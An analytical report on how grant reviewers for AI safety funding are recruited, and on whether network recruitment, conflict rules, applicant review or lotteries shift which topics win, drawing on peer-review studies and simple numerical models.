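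Most of these rules concern a reviewer's ties to applicants rather than to funders. NSF promised to avoid reviewers who had conflicts "with the proposal", but its review rules for the programme did not mention reviewers who held grants from Open Philanthropy. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the AI Safety Institute kept its own staff and UKRI's out of the sift, but that rule did not exclude people who had received money from either body.

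### How exclusions change a small field

The rules mainly target ties to applicants, so they can raise the share of reviewers who have ties to a funder, even if everyone applies them honestly. Suppose 400 people are qualified to review for a programme, and 100 of them (25%) have ties to one of its funders. If conflicts with applicants rule out half of the 300 people without funder ties but only a fifth of the 100 with them, 150 and 80 people remain. About 35% of the remaining 230 then have ties to a funder.

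Conflict-of-interest rules could easily exclude more potential reviewers who have no ties to a funder than reviewers who do. Many of those without ties would be academics, who want the grants themselves or work with someone who does, whereas staff at companies and foundations seldom apply. NSF barred its partners' employees from joining proposals, which would have left them with fewer conflicts than almost anyone else in the field. They would therefore have passed the conflict check easily in a programme that let a co-funder's staff score proposals.

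The change matters more on a panel than it appears to from the two percentages. If a programme officer drew ten panellists at random from the original 400, at least five would have ties to a funder about 8% of the time. Drawing from the remaining 230 would raise that to about 24%.

Conflict rules can also lower the share of tied reviewers. If most of the tied people are the funder's past grantees, they may be applying again or working with people who are. If conflicts removed half of the tied people and only a fifth of the untied people, 50 tied and 240 untied people would remain, and the tied share would fall from 25% to about 17%. If both groups lost the same proportion, the share would stay at 25%. The result depends on how the two exclusion rates compare, and a funder could calculate both from its own records without naming anyone.

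The example also assumes that a conflict excludes a person from the whole programme, as in a competition that bars all applicants from reviewing. If a conflict excludes a reviewer only from the proposal concerned, all 400 people can still review some proposals, and the tied share rises only on proposals whose authors have many connections among the untied.

A funder could also exclude people with ties to itself, but that would leave fewer reviewers. A competition with 300 applications and three reviewers for each needs 900 reviews. That is about two each for 400 people, four each for 230, or six each for the 150 who have no disqualifying ties of either kind. In a field this size, the stricter rule is workable if those 150 agree to review and together know all the subjects. With 800 applications, they would have to write 16 reviews each.

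### What the trials found

The largest comparison of recruitment methods comes from astronomy. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, moved most of its proposals to distributed review in 2021. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that applicants favoured much the same scientific areas and kinds of lead researcher as the earlier panels had. Judgements of individual proposals varied widely under both systems. *Change the Funnel* gives figures from a study by Carpenter and Corvillón, which covered 8,086 proposals and 80,814 distributed reviews. The typical spread in the ranks given to the same proposal was 2.63 places under distributed review, compared with 2.59 among panellists before they met and 2.40 after they had talked.

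Applicants disagreed with one another about as much as chosen experts did, and discussion removed only about 7% of the panellists' disagreement. The comparison covers different years, and ALMA began hiding applicants' and reviewers' identities from each other when it changed the method, so Carpenter and Corvillón do not claim that the method caused any of the differences. Telescope users are also a close community, and the panellists and applicants were probably much the same people. In AI safety, switching from hand-picked reviewers to applicants could change the mix of reviewers much more.

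The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, ran the cleaner experiment by putting all 140 proposals in a humanities and cultural studies competition through both applicant review and panel review. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the competition. In the first system, 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals, and the foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed average, which ignores the most extreme scores. In the second, the foundation's staff drew up a shortlist, which eight panellists reviewed and discussed. The foundation had committed in advance to funding the choices of both.

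Applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. By comparison, two random selections of those sizes would share fewer than one on average. *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, from the Research on Research Institute, whose researchers ran the evaluation, reports that eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the last stage of the panel's process. The applicants and the panel therefore agreed more on which proposals were respectable than on which of those should win.

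Much of the disagreement was probably noise. In *Applicants as Reviewers*, the team redrew the sample of reviews 500 times and recalculated the winners each time. On average, only about five and a half of the original ten won again. Differences between reviewers, some of whom were harsher than others, accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals accounted for 9%. The panel's choices may have been just as unstable, but nobody ran a second panel on the same proposals to check.

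Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) reports that unfairly low scores for rivals, a common fear, did not appear to be widespread in the trial, partly because of the trimming. Interviewees and survey respondents complained about the extra work for applicants, the lack of discussion and reviewers who seemed not to know the subject. However, average reviewing time per person fell by about 60%, and each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. The Volkswagen Foundation concluded that the method would not completely replace panels but could improve review for some types of funding.

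Britain's trial is closer to AI safety in subject but weaker in design. It covered one competition, the fellowships on AI and science, which ran alongside an international group of fellows with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and a Canadian research council. Each applicant reviewed eight to ten proposals, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science*. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that decisions came 53% to 65% faster than in typical UKRI competitions, saving about three months. No panel judged the same applications, so the trial cannot show whether a panel would have chosen different fellows.

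The trial's most useful result for other funders is that agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly the gain expected from averaging more opinions, and the same calculation gives about 0.3 for two reviewers, NSF's current minimum. NSF's reviewers are hand-picked specialists and may agree more than early-career applicants do. If they don't, the score of a proposal with only two reviewers depends heavily on which two people the programme officer chose.

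The UK government plans to extend distributed review to every UKRI research council, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*. There is far less evidence on open calls for volunteers. The Metascience Unit has run an internal study of whether motivational nudges persuade reviewers to take part, but this doesn't show whether volunteers judge proposals differently from reviewers a funder would pick. AISI could have tested this in the Systemic AI Safety Grants by sending some of the 300 applications to both volunteers and hand-picked reviewers and comparing the scores. It reported only one sift, so there is nothing to compare the volunteers with.

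## How could recruiting through funders' networks reproduce the funders' priorities?

A funder can influence which projects win without reading a proposal or instructing a reviewer. The researchers it funds use the money to publish and train students, and so become well-known experts. When a programme officer needs reviewers, she asks some of them. They score proposals on the kind of problem they work on a little higher, the winners become better known, and some of them review in the next round. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and every reviewer could pass a conflict check, since those checks mostly look for ties to applicants.

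The argument needs all of these steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### What has to be true at each step

A funder's choice of whom to support matters only if the people it rejects struggle to get money elsewhere. Among philanthropists, Coefficient Giving dominates. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good), claims that Coefficient Giving gives more to AI safety than any other actor, in almost all cases at least ten times as much. Coefficient Giving has urged new philanthropists to enter the field, partly so that they can support organisations that Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, is not well placed to back. But researchers rejected by one philanthropist can also apply to governments and AI companies, which fund safety research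 too.

For a funder's earlier grants to affect who is recruited, they must also come before the recipients' reputations, because a programme officer would have found anyone who was already prominent. Training schemes most plausibly meet this condition. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a tight circle of donors aligned with effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Someone who entered the field through MATS may be a plausible reviewer five years later.

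Next, a recruiter has to look for reviewers among these people. This step is the least documented, and some recruitment routes avoid it, such as the open survey for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. In a jointly funded programme, the network may also belong to a co-funder while the recruiter works for somebody else. An NSF officer who picks specialists in verifying aircraft software may recruit few people from Open Philanthropy's network. The step is more plausible for the Alignment Project, whose likely sift reviewers, advisers and co-funders mostly work on the same few problems.

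Recruiting through funders' networks reproduces the funders' priorities only if the reviewers recruited this way favour the funder's topics more than other qualified people would. If all machine learning researchers share a preference, it makes no difference which of them the funder invites. Some preferences do seem to depend on training. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about how useful various methods would be against four risks, from skill erosion to human extinction. Technical researchers showed a significantly weaker preference for studies of human subjects than social researchers did. The respondents rated methods in the abstract and scored no proposals, and many presumably had no connection to any given funder. A panel of computer scientists could therefore mark down interview studies whether or not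 a foundation had ever paid its members.

For the funders' priorities to be reproduced, the winners also have to shape the next round. The AI Safety Institute planned for this in the Systemic AI Safety Grants. It told applicants that it expected the first phase's results to help guide its funding decisions in the second, and it counted "a shared understanding of Systemic AI Safety" among the winners as a criterion of success. This is a sensible way to build a new field, but it gives past winners a say in what the next competition is about, even if none of them reviews proposals for it.

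### How closely knit the field is

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human existence, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and found that in each, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

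This supports the early steps of the chain. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study who reviews grants, and people who share values can still disagree about which projects to fund. One episode in their paper also counts against the idea that a single funder decides who belongs to the community. The FTX Future Fund, one of its large backers, dissolved when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022, yet they describe the community as still strong.

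Critics and insiders have read the study differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper on race and AI safety, presents the community as insular and held together partly by "overlapping funding networks". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study as a fair warning about close-knit networks and reliance on reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their methods and evidence for outsiders to check their claims. That would help with research papers but would do less for grant review, where reviewers judge work that hasn't been done yet.

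An article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, reports that funders, non-profit staff and company researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model's circuits) to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", though he is a party to that dispute, as he considers the approach misguided. The article also notes that close ties are hardly surprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade and has few experienced people, and that they let people share information quickly. One independent researcher said that vetting applicants to his team was much easier when he already knew them, and the same is presumably true for a programme officer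 with two weeks to fill a panel.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (which deals more with present harms such as discrimination) from twelve conferences. About 83% of co-authorships were within one of the two communities. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. A programme officer who asked a safety researcher to recommend a co-author would therefore be referred to another safety researcher roughly three times in four.

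Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results look less dramatic on inspection. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. That figure was still about 53% after the labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration has little to do with the divide. And 51% of the authors in the network had used vocabulary from both sides in their papers. The map leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much alignment research first appears, and has no information on who paid for the work. It shows that a recruiter who follows co-authorship will tend to stay in the safety community, which is much wider than any one funder's network.

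### How large the effect could be

A small model helps to show how much such a preference could matter. Suppose a proposal's score from one reviewer is

score = quality + noise + b

where noise is the reviewer's error, and b is a bonus that reviewers in the funder network give, perhaps unknowingly, to the funder's favoured topic. Reviewers outside the network give no bonus. If a share s of the panel is in the network, the average score on the favoured topic rises by s × b.

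Suppose a programme receives 200 proposals, 100 on the favoured topic and 100 on another, equally good on average, and can fund the top 40. Panel scores on each topic have a standard deviation of 1, and b is 0.5, equivalent to one point on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of two.

With two network reviewers on a panel of ten (s = 0.2), the favoured topic's scores rise by 0.1 and it receives about 53.5% of the awards, or 21 of the 40. An even-handed panel would give it at least that many by chance about four times in ten. With eight network reviewers, its scores rise by 0.4 and it receives about 64%, or 25 or 26 awards. Its applicants succeed about 25% of the time and the others about 15%. In this range, each network reviewer who replaces an outsider shifts roughly 0.7 of an award to the favoured topic.

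Favouring one topic lowers the quality of the funded projects only slightly. If half of the variation in panel scores comes from real differences in quality and half from noise, having eight network reviewers reduces the winners' average advantage in quality over the typical applicant by only about 2%, because the extra winners on the favoured topic are nearly as good as the proposals they displace. A funder that checked only whether its projects were turning out well would probably not notice that the mix of topics had changed considerably.

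A second stage with the same tilt adds to the effect. Suppose a sift cuts the 200 proposals to 80 and a panel then funds 40 of them. The favoured topic gets about 60% of the awards if only the sift has the 0.4 tilt, 58% if only the panel has it, and 67% if both do. When both are tilted, the panel starts with a shortlist of about 48 proposals on the favoured topic and 32 on the other, then favours the same topic again. The sift favours the topic by odds of about 1.5 to 1 and the panel by 1.4 to 1, which multiply to about 2 to 1.

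This assumes that the shortlisted proposals on the two topics are equally good. But proposals on the topic the sift reviewers favoured less had to be stronger to get shortlisted, so they would be slightly better on average. An even-handed panel would therefore undo some of the sift's bias. A panel from the same network as the sift reviewers would undo less of it, or none.

Repeated competitions increase the favoured topic's share less than the chain suggests, at least if only the reviewers change. Suppose every winner on the favoured topic joins the network and the next round's panel is drawn at random from the winners. Starting from s = 0.2, the favoured topic's share rises from 53.5% in the first round to about 59% in the second, then settles just above 60%, because some winners always come from the other topic.

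The loop grows without a natural limit only if applicants also switch to the topics that get funded. If the network's share of the panel stays at 0.2 but each round's applications match the topic mix of the previous round's awards, the favoured topic reaches about 67% by the fifth round and keeps rising. Researchers change subject more slowly than this in practice. Still, on these assumptions, a small reviewer bias does more lasting harm by leading people to stop applying than by rejecting them.

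### Other explanations for the same winners

A list of winners on the funder's favourite topics would fit this model, but it would fit several other explanations too.

The simplest explanation for grants matching the funders' priorities is that the call asked for those topics, as AISI's did for the Alignment Project. The scope of the Systemic AI Safety Grants was "deliberately broad", so a narrow set of winners there would be harder to attribute to the call. Comparing success rates by topic would help separate the effect of the call from reviewers' preferences. If the call only attracted more applications on a topic, that topic would win more grants, but its applicants would succeed about as often as everyone else. If reviewers also favoured the topic, its success rate would rise too. AISI could compare success rates for the Alignment Project, since it asked every applicant to name a priority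 area.

Some researchers may also rule themselves out. A sociologist who believes that a programme is for computer scientists doesn't apply, so she is missing from the pool even though no reviewer rejected her. Bo and colleagues interviewed one researcher who takes part in grant reviews and had seen promising movement towards including social research in AI safety and ethics funding. If potential applicants have not noticed this change, they would stay away for a while even if reviewers were open-minded. Self-selection can also make success rates misleading. If only the boldest sociologists apply, their proposals may be unusually good, and a normal success rate would then hide a bias against them.

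A defender of network recruitment could accept that reviewers give higher scores to their own topic and argue that the higher scores are deserved. People who have worked on a problem for years can tell a promising approach from one that has already failed, so the b in the model might be knowledge that outsiders lack. Even if b is a bias, the reviewers' expertise may outweigh it. In the example above, replacing all eight network reviewers with outsiders removes the bias, but if the outsiders raised the variance of the noise in panel scores by a fifth, the winners' advantage in quality would fall by about 5%, compared with the 2% lost to the bias. The defence is weaker if the network's members learned the subject from the same few mentors, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their scores would not remove those mistakes.

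A funder could test this by sending the same proposals to reviewers inside and outside its network. A gap between their scores that appeared only on the favoured topic would measure b directly, but it wouldn't show which reviewers were right. To find that out, the funder would have to wait for the projects' results and compare the narrowest winners on each topic. In the example with s = 0.8, a favoured proposal could win with a score, before the bonus, of 0.66 standard deviations above the average, while the other topic's proposals needed 1.06. If the bonus is a bias, the favoured topic's narrowest winners should turn out worse than the other topic's, and if it is knowledge, they should do equally well. The test would need many projects because review scores predict later results poorly, according to several findings cited in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*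 (2025).

The last explanation is that the funder wants its aims followed and is entitled to expect this. A foundation that funds research on deceptive AI has no duty to pay for research on traffic signals, and a government institute has a remit from ministers. If the published criteria give credit for fitting those aims, then b is part of the quality that reviewers are supposed to measure. Success rates can't be used to decide whether this is legitimate. That depends on whether applicants could have known about the preference before they spent weeks on a proposal and, in a jointly funded programme, whether the other funders agreed to it. Otherwise, public money could be spent on a foundation's priorities because the foundation's grantees happened to be the reviewers everybody knew.

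### Changing who nominates, and drawing lots

The table gives the favoured topic's share of the 40 awards under different arrangements. Without any bonus, it would be 50%.

| Arrangement | Network's share of the panel | Favoured topic's share of awards |
|---|---|---|
| Few network reviewers | 20% | 53.5% |
| Mostly network reviewers | 80% | 64% |
| Four nominators with separate contacts | 35% | 56% |
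| Four nominators with overlapping contacts | 65% | 61% |
| Top 20 funded, a draw among the next 40 for 20 more grants | 80% | 63% |
| A draw among the top 50% | 80% | 58% |
| A draw among the top 60% | 80% | 56% |

In the rows on nominators, a programme officer choosing alone from her own contacts would fill 80% of the panel with network members. She now picks only a quarter of the panel, and three other people pick the rest. If a fifth of the people they suggest are in the network, the tilt shrinks by more than half. If three-fifths are, it hardly shrinks. Adding nominators changes little when they all know the same people, and the co-authorship data suggest that this would be a real danger if all four came from AI safety.

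Co-funders each have their own contacts, so using them as nominators could partly cancel out their separate priorities. It would still disadvantage topics that none of them favours. If 40% of a panel favours one topic and another 40% favours a second, neither gains on the other, but both gain on a third topic that no funder backs. If all three topics were equally good and the same size, the topic without a backer would get about 27% of the awards instead of 33%.

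Funders can also award some of the grants by lot. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* traces partial randomisation in research funding to the Health Research Council of New Zealand in 2013, followed by the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. How much a draw reduces the bias depends on how many proposals enter it. A draw among borderline cases leaves the bias almost intact, because reviewers still decide which proposals are clear winners and which are borderline. A draw among everything above a modest threshold removes over half of the bias, but it also ignores most of what reviewers know about which proposals are best. In the model, the favoured topic gets the same 58% whether lots cut the 200 proposals to 80 and the panel then picks 40, or the panel first picks the top half and the draw follows.

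### What trials of partial randomisation have found

No trial has tested whether drawing lots reduces the influence of a funder's network. Most have looked at applicants' sex, ethnicity or institution, which are easier to record than ties to a funder, but they still show where in the process a draw makes a difference.

From 2023, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, could allocate grants by lot among proposals just below its top band. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compares about 600 applications under this scheme with about 600 under its predecessors. Gaps in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all somewhat smaller after the change, but none of the reductions was statistically significant, and they partly reflected luck in the draw. For example, the gap between white applicants and others was about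 9 percentage points, whereas a typical draw would have left about 12. A draw doesn't change the decisions that place proposals in bands, and NERC calculated that even entering every fundable proposal in the draw had little potential to reduce the gaps substantially.

In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small research grants partly by lottery. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the academy draws lots among the roughly 60% that pass. The scheme is jointly funded by the UK's science department, the Leverhulme Trust, Wellcome and others. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and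 their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from changes in who applied rather than in how judges treated applicants. An earlier retrospective analysis of the academy's own competitions is consistent with this. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports that Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, two academics who study research funding, found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography.

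The rise in applications might have had other causes, such as tighter budgets elsewhere. To allow for such trends, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships. They still found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. One of the three works for the academy, but the comparison is a reasonable design. If people apply when they believe insiders have less control over the result, a funder's reputation for choosing reviewers from its own circle could shrink its pool of applicants, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

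The closest evidence on topics comes from a German funder, the Volkswagen Foundation. From 2017, in its "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas, a jury chose 15 to 20 proposals per round, and the foundation then drew the same number from a drum holding all the proposals the jury had found eligible. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, in line with their share of applicants. The evaluators attributed this to the draw benefiting younger researchers, more of whom are women. Grantees agreed that a draw gives a chance to subjects with few representatives on the jury, but they had all just won, and a count of subjects before and after would have been stronger evidence.

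Critics at a conference the foundation held in 2022 objected that lots make funding arbitrary. The foundation replied that 60% of projects led to publications under both methods. This is somewhat reassuring, but publishing something is a low bar, and the drawn proposals had already passed the jury's check. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German funding line that instead drew lots before anyone reviewed the proposals. Compared with an earlier procedure, submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women rose by 23%. They estimated that the cost was 68% lower than that of ordinary single-stage peer review. Only about half of the applicants preferred the lottery to conventional review.

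AISI reserved the right to use partial randomisation when sifting applications for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The model and NERC's results both suggest that a draw covering only borderline proposals would have changed the shortlist's make-up very little. A draw among all competent applications would have done more for AISI's aim of reaching groups it had overlooked. To attract such groups, as the British Academy did, AISI would probably have had to promise a draw when it opened the competition.

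## Do reviewers favour applicants and ideas close to their own?

Recruiting reviewers through networks can bias awards only if reviewers score familiar work differently from unfamiliar work. Most tests of this have been outside AI safety, at large medical and national funders that hold records of thousands of applications and have sometimes let outsiders analyse them.

A reviewer can be close to a proposal because she knows the applicant or because she works on similar ideas. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover the first kind of closeness. In 1991, the sociologists Travis and Collins used the term "cognitive particularism" for a preference for one's own school of thought. In a small field, personal and intellectual closeness are hard to separate because people who share ideas soon meet.

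### A friend on the committee

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) is the best-known study of personal ties between reviewers and applicants. Wennerås and Wold went to court for the reviewers' scores after the Swedish Medical Research Council refused to release them, and in 1995 an appeal court ruled that the scores were official documents open to anyone under Swedish law. The study covers that year's competition for postdoctoral fellowships, in which 114 people applied for 20 places. Five committee members marked each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, on the relevance of the proposal and on its methods, and the council multiplied the three marks together.

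Wennerås and Wold used regression to predict the competence mark from the applicant's publications, sex, field, university, affiliation with a committee member and several other characteristics. Affiliated applicants scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex with an equally strong record. For a man with average marks, that would raise the product of his marks by about 9%.

An applicant needed 67 extra "impact points" to earn the same bonus through publications, and the average applicant had 40 in total. Impact points are the sum of the impact factors of the journals an applicant had published in, and a journal's impact factor is roughly how often other papers cite its average article. The bonus was about as large as the one the committees gave to men.

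The council did not let committee members score applicants they were affiliated with, so the extra marks came from the other members. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these "neutral" members had raised their scores for a colleague's associates. If so, having a member sit out a decision does not remove that member's influence.

The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. About 12% or 13% of applicants had a tie, so the result is based on about 14 people, and the bonus could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 105 impact points. Journal prestige is also a crude measure of a young scientist's ability. Applicants with ties had better records on average, and some may also have had strengths that a publication list does not show, which the committee might have known about from the colleague who sat out.

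Few people have repeated the exercise, because funders seldom release the records. Sandstrom (2011) mentions only a handful of studies, including a Swedish follow-up that he published with Hällsten in 2008, which also found that having a friend on the committee helped applicants. Both Swedish studies counted only the ties that committee members had declared, so an applicant with an undeclared friend counted as having none, which would make the measured bonus too small.

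Tamblyn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canadian health research. According to the McGill Reporter's *Potential gender bias against female researchers in peer review of research grants*, applications received better ratings when there was a conflict of interest on the panel, when all the reviewers had high expertise, and when the reviewers worked only in the applicant's own scientific domain. The higher ratings for applications with a conflict may be the same effect as in Sweden, if the Canadian panellists also had to leave the scoring of their associates to others.

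### Reviewers whom the applicants suggested

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) used to let applicants propose reviewers, as NSF does. Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, studied 38,250 reviews of 12,294 proposals in medicine, the natural sciences, engineering, the humanities and social science. About 23% of the reviews came from people the applicants had named.

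Foundation staff had already rejected any nominee who had published with the applicant in the previous five years, worked at the same institution or applied to the same call. On a scale from 1 to 6, the remaining nominees still gave an average score of 5.12, compared with 4.43 from other reviewers. After adjusting for field, period, nationality and other characteristics of the applicants and reviewers, Severin and colleagues found a gap of 0.49 points. That is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, close to the made-up bonuses in the earlier examples, and about six times the adjusted gap between scores for male and female applicants.

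The nominees might have had ties that the vetting missed, or they might have known the subject better and seen merit that others overlooked. The SNSF thought bias was more likely, and so did the Australian Research Council after it found a similar gap. The SNSF stopped letting applicants suggest reviewers in 2016, but they could still ask it to exclude someone.

Several of Severin's co-authors worked for the foundation. The study covers scores but not awards, so it is unclear how many grants the generous reviews won. When an expert was too busy to review and recommended somebody else, the study counted the substitute among the foundation's own choices. The gap therefore shows that people the applicants name are generous, but it doesn't show whether people found through the foundation's contacts are generous, which would matter for AI safety.

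### Bias and better information

The economist Li tried to separate reviewers' bias from their better knowledge of the subject at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most of the figures below come from her working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which covers 93,558 applications for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, from 1992 to 2005.

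Li treated an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The NIH bars applicants' co-authors, colleagues and supervisors from the discussion and the vote, but not people who have only cited the applicants' work. One NIH reviewer whom Li quotes described the temptation to think that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

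Li also needed a measure of quality for unfunded applications. R01 applicants must show such strong preliminary results that much of the research is often nearly finished when they apply. She therefore counted the later citations of papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, which was too soon for the grant to have paid for the work. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score and found that the funded ones did not have systematically more citations.

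Reviewers cite good scientists more, so simply comparing applicants they had cited with those they hadn't would confuse closeness with merit. Li avoided this by using the two kinds of member on NIH committees. An average meeting had 17 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 "temporary" ones. Permanent members handle more applications and have more influence, but the two groups are otherwise similar scientists, and often the same people in different years. Li compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones.

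In simplified form, her equation is

chance of funding = a + c × Q + b × R + e × (Q × R)

where Q is the quality of the application and R is the number of permanent members close to the applicant, among applicants with the same total number of close reviewers. If b is above zero, close applicants do better whatever their quality, which Li counts as bias. If e is above zero, quality makes more difference to close applicants, so strong ones gain and weak ones lose. She counts that as expertise.

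She found that reviewers favoured applicants close to them but were also better at judging their quality. Each extra permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, which is less than one percentage point because only about 21% of applications succeeded. A quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality had the same effect. The raw gap was 3.3 percentage points, but most of it disappeared once she compared applicants with similar records and the same number of close reviewers. The link between quality and funding was more than 50% stronger for applicants who had a close permanent member.

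Li then calculated that if committees treated these applicants as strangers, they would lose both the bias and the expertise, and the quality of the funded research would fall by 2% to 3%. The published article, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the final version at around 3%.

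The main weakness is that Li measures quality by citations. She acknowledges that if scientists cite established colleagues because they are established, biased decisions will look justified and her estimate of bias will be too low. This would be worse in a field where the reviewers, the applicants and the people who later cite the work all belong to one community. Her method also compares more influential close reviewers with less influential ones, so it probably misses some of the effect of having any close reviewer. She reports similar results from an alternative method that follows the same applicant across meetings.

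Li's main calculation also leaves out people discouraged by bias. In *When the Experts Are Biased* (Love), she points out that researchers who expect a committee to dislike their field may put less effort into their research and applications. She made a similar point to the American Economic Association, saying that some students may avoid "clubby" fields altogether.

### Experts who are harder on their own field

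Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They ran a grant competition to test how scores depend on "intellectual distance", the gap between the knowledge in a proposal and the reviewer's own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that, in such a blinded experiment, reviewers closer to the applicant's subject were harsher.

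Both findings can be true. A specialist notices weaknesses that an outsider misses, which lowers her scores, but she may also like the topic or the applicants, which raises them. Suppose half the proposals in a field have a flaw that only a specialist would notice, and the flaw deserves a two-point deduction on a ten-point scale. An outsider gives every proposal 6. A specialist who does not know who the applicants are gives the sound proposals 6 and the flawed ones 4, an average of 5. If she learns their names and adds 1.2 points to each score because she admires their earlier work, her average rises to 6.2, slightly above the outsider's.

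In both cases she can tell the sound proposals from the flawed ones and the outsider can't. This fits Li's finding that close reviewers are kinder and better at judging quality, as well as the harsher marks given under blinding. The numbers are invented, and no one has shown that this is why the studies differ.

Their measures of closeness also differ. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found the applicant's work useful, whereas a reviewer whose expertise overlaps with a proposal may be a rival. Rivalry could help explain why, in the Swiss data, reviewers based in Switzerland gave scores 0.47 points lower than reviewers abroad, after adjustment. Severin and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that Swiss reviewers mark down competitors for the same money or that they know the local research better.

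In a jointly funded programme, network recruitment could even hurt the funder's favourite topic, because specialists give harsher marks. Suppose that topic is interpretability, and specialists judge those proposals while generalists judge the ones on economics. If names are hidden, a flawed economics proposal would get 6 and a flawed interpretability proposal 4, using the marks in the example above. Interpretability would then win fewer grants than if generalists had judged everything. These studies suggest that the bonus in the model of network recruitment is more likely when reviewers know who is applying.

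### How little reviewers agree

Reviewers who read the same proposal often agree only slightly more than chance would produce. If r is the agreement between two individual reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between the average scores of two separate groups of n reviewers is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The UK Metascience Unit's figure of 0.4 for three reviewers gives an r of about 0.18.

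With r that low, the choice of reviewers matters a great deal for any single proposal. The table shows this for a programme that funds the top fifth of a large number of proposals. A "friendly" reviewer adds 0.4 of a standard deviation to her score for one particular proposal, about the size of the Swiss bonus, and no other proposal gets a bonus.

| Reviewers per proposal | Agreement between two such groups | Chance that a winner would win again with new reviewers | Chance of funding with no friendly reviewer | With one friendly reviewer | With only friendly reviewers |
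|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 33% | 20% | 28% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 38% | 20% | 26% | 40% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 54% | 20% | 22% | 47% |

With NSF's minimum of two reviewers, two-thirds of the winning proposals would have lost if the programme officer had picked two other reviewers. Most of this variation is random, affecting all topics equally and averaging out over many proposals.

The last two columns show the effect of adding reviewers. One friend in a group of nine hardly matters, because her score is averaged with eight others. But if every reviewer is friendly, adding more increases the bias. Averaging nine scores removes most of the luck and leaves the shared bonus, so the favoured proposal's chance rises from 37% to 47%. A funder that recruited all its reviewers from one circle could therefore add reviewers and see agreement rise while the competition became more biased.

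High agreement is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are right. A better test is whether their scores predict results. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores led to better research, as measured by publications, citations and patents, even among investigators with similar publication records, institutions and earlier grants.

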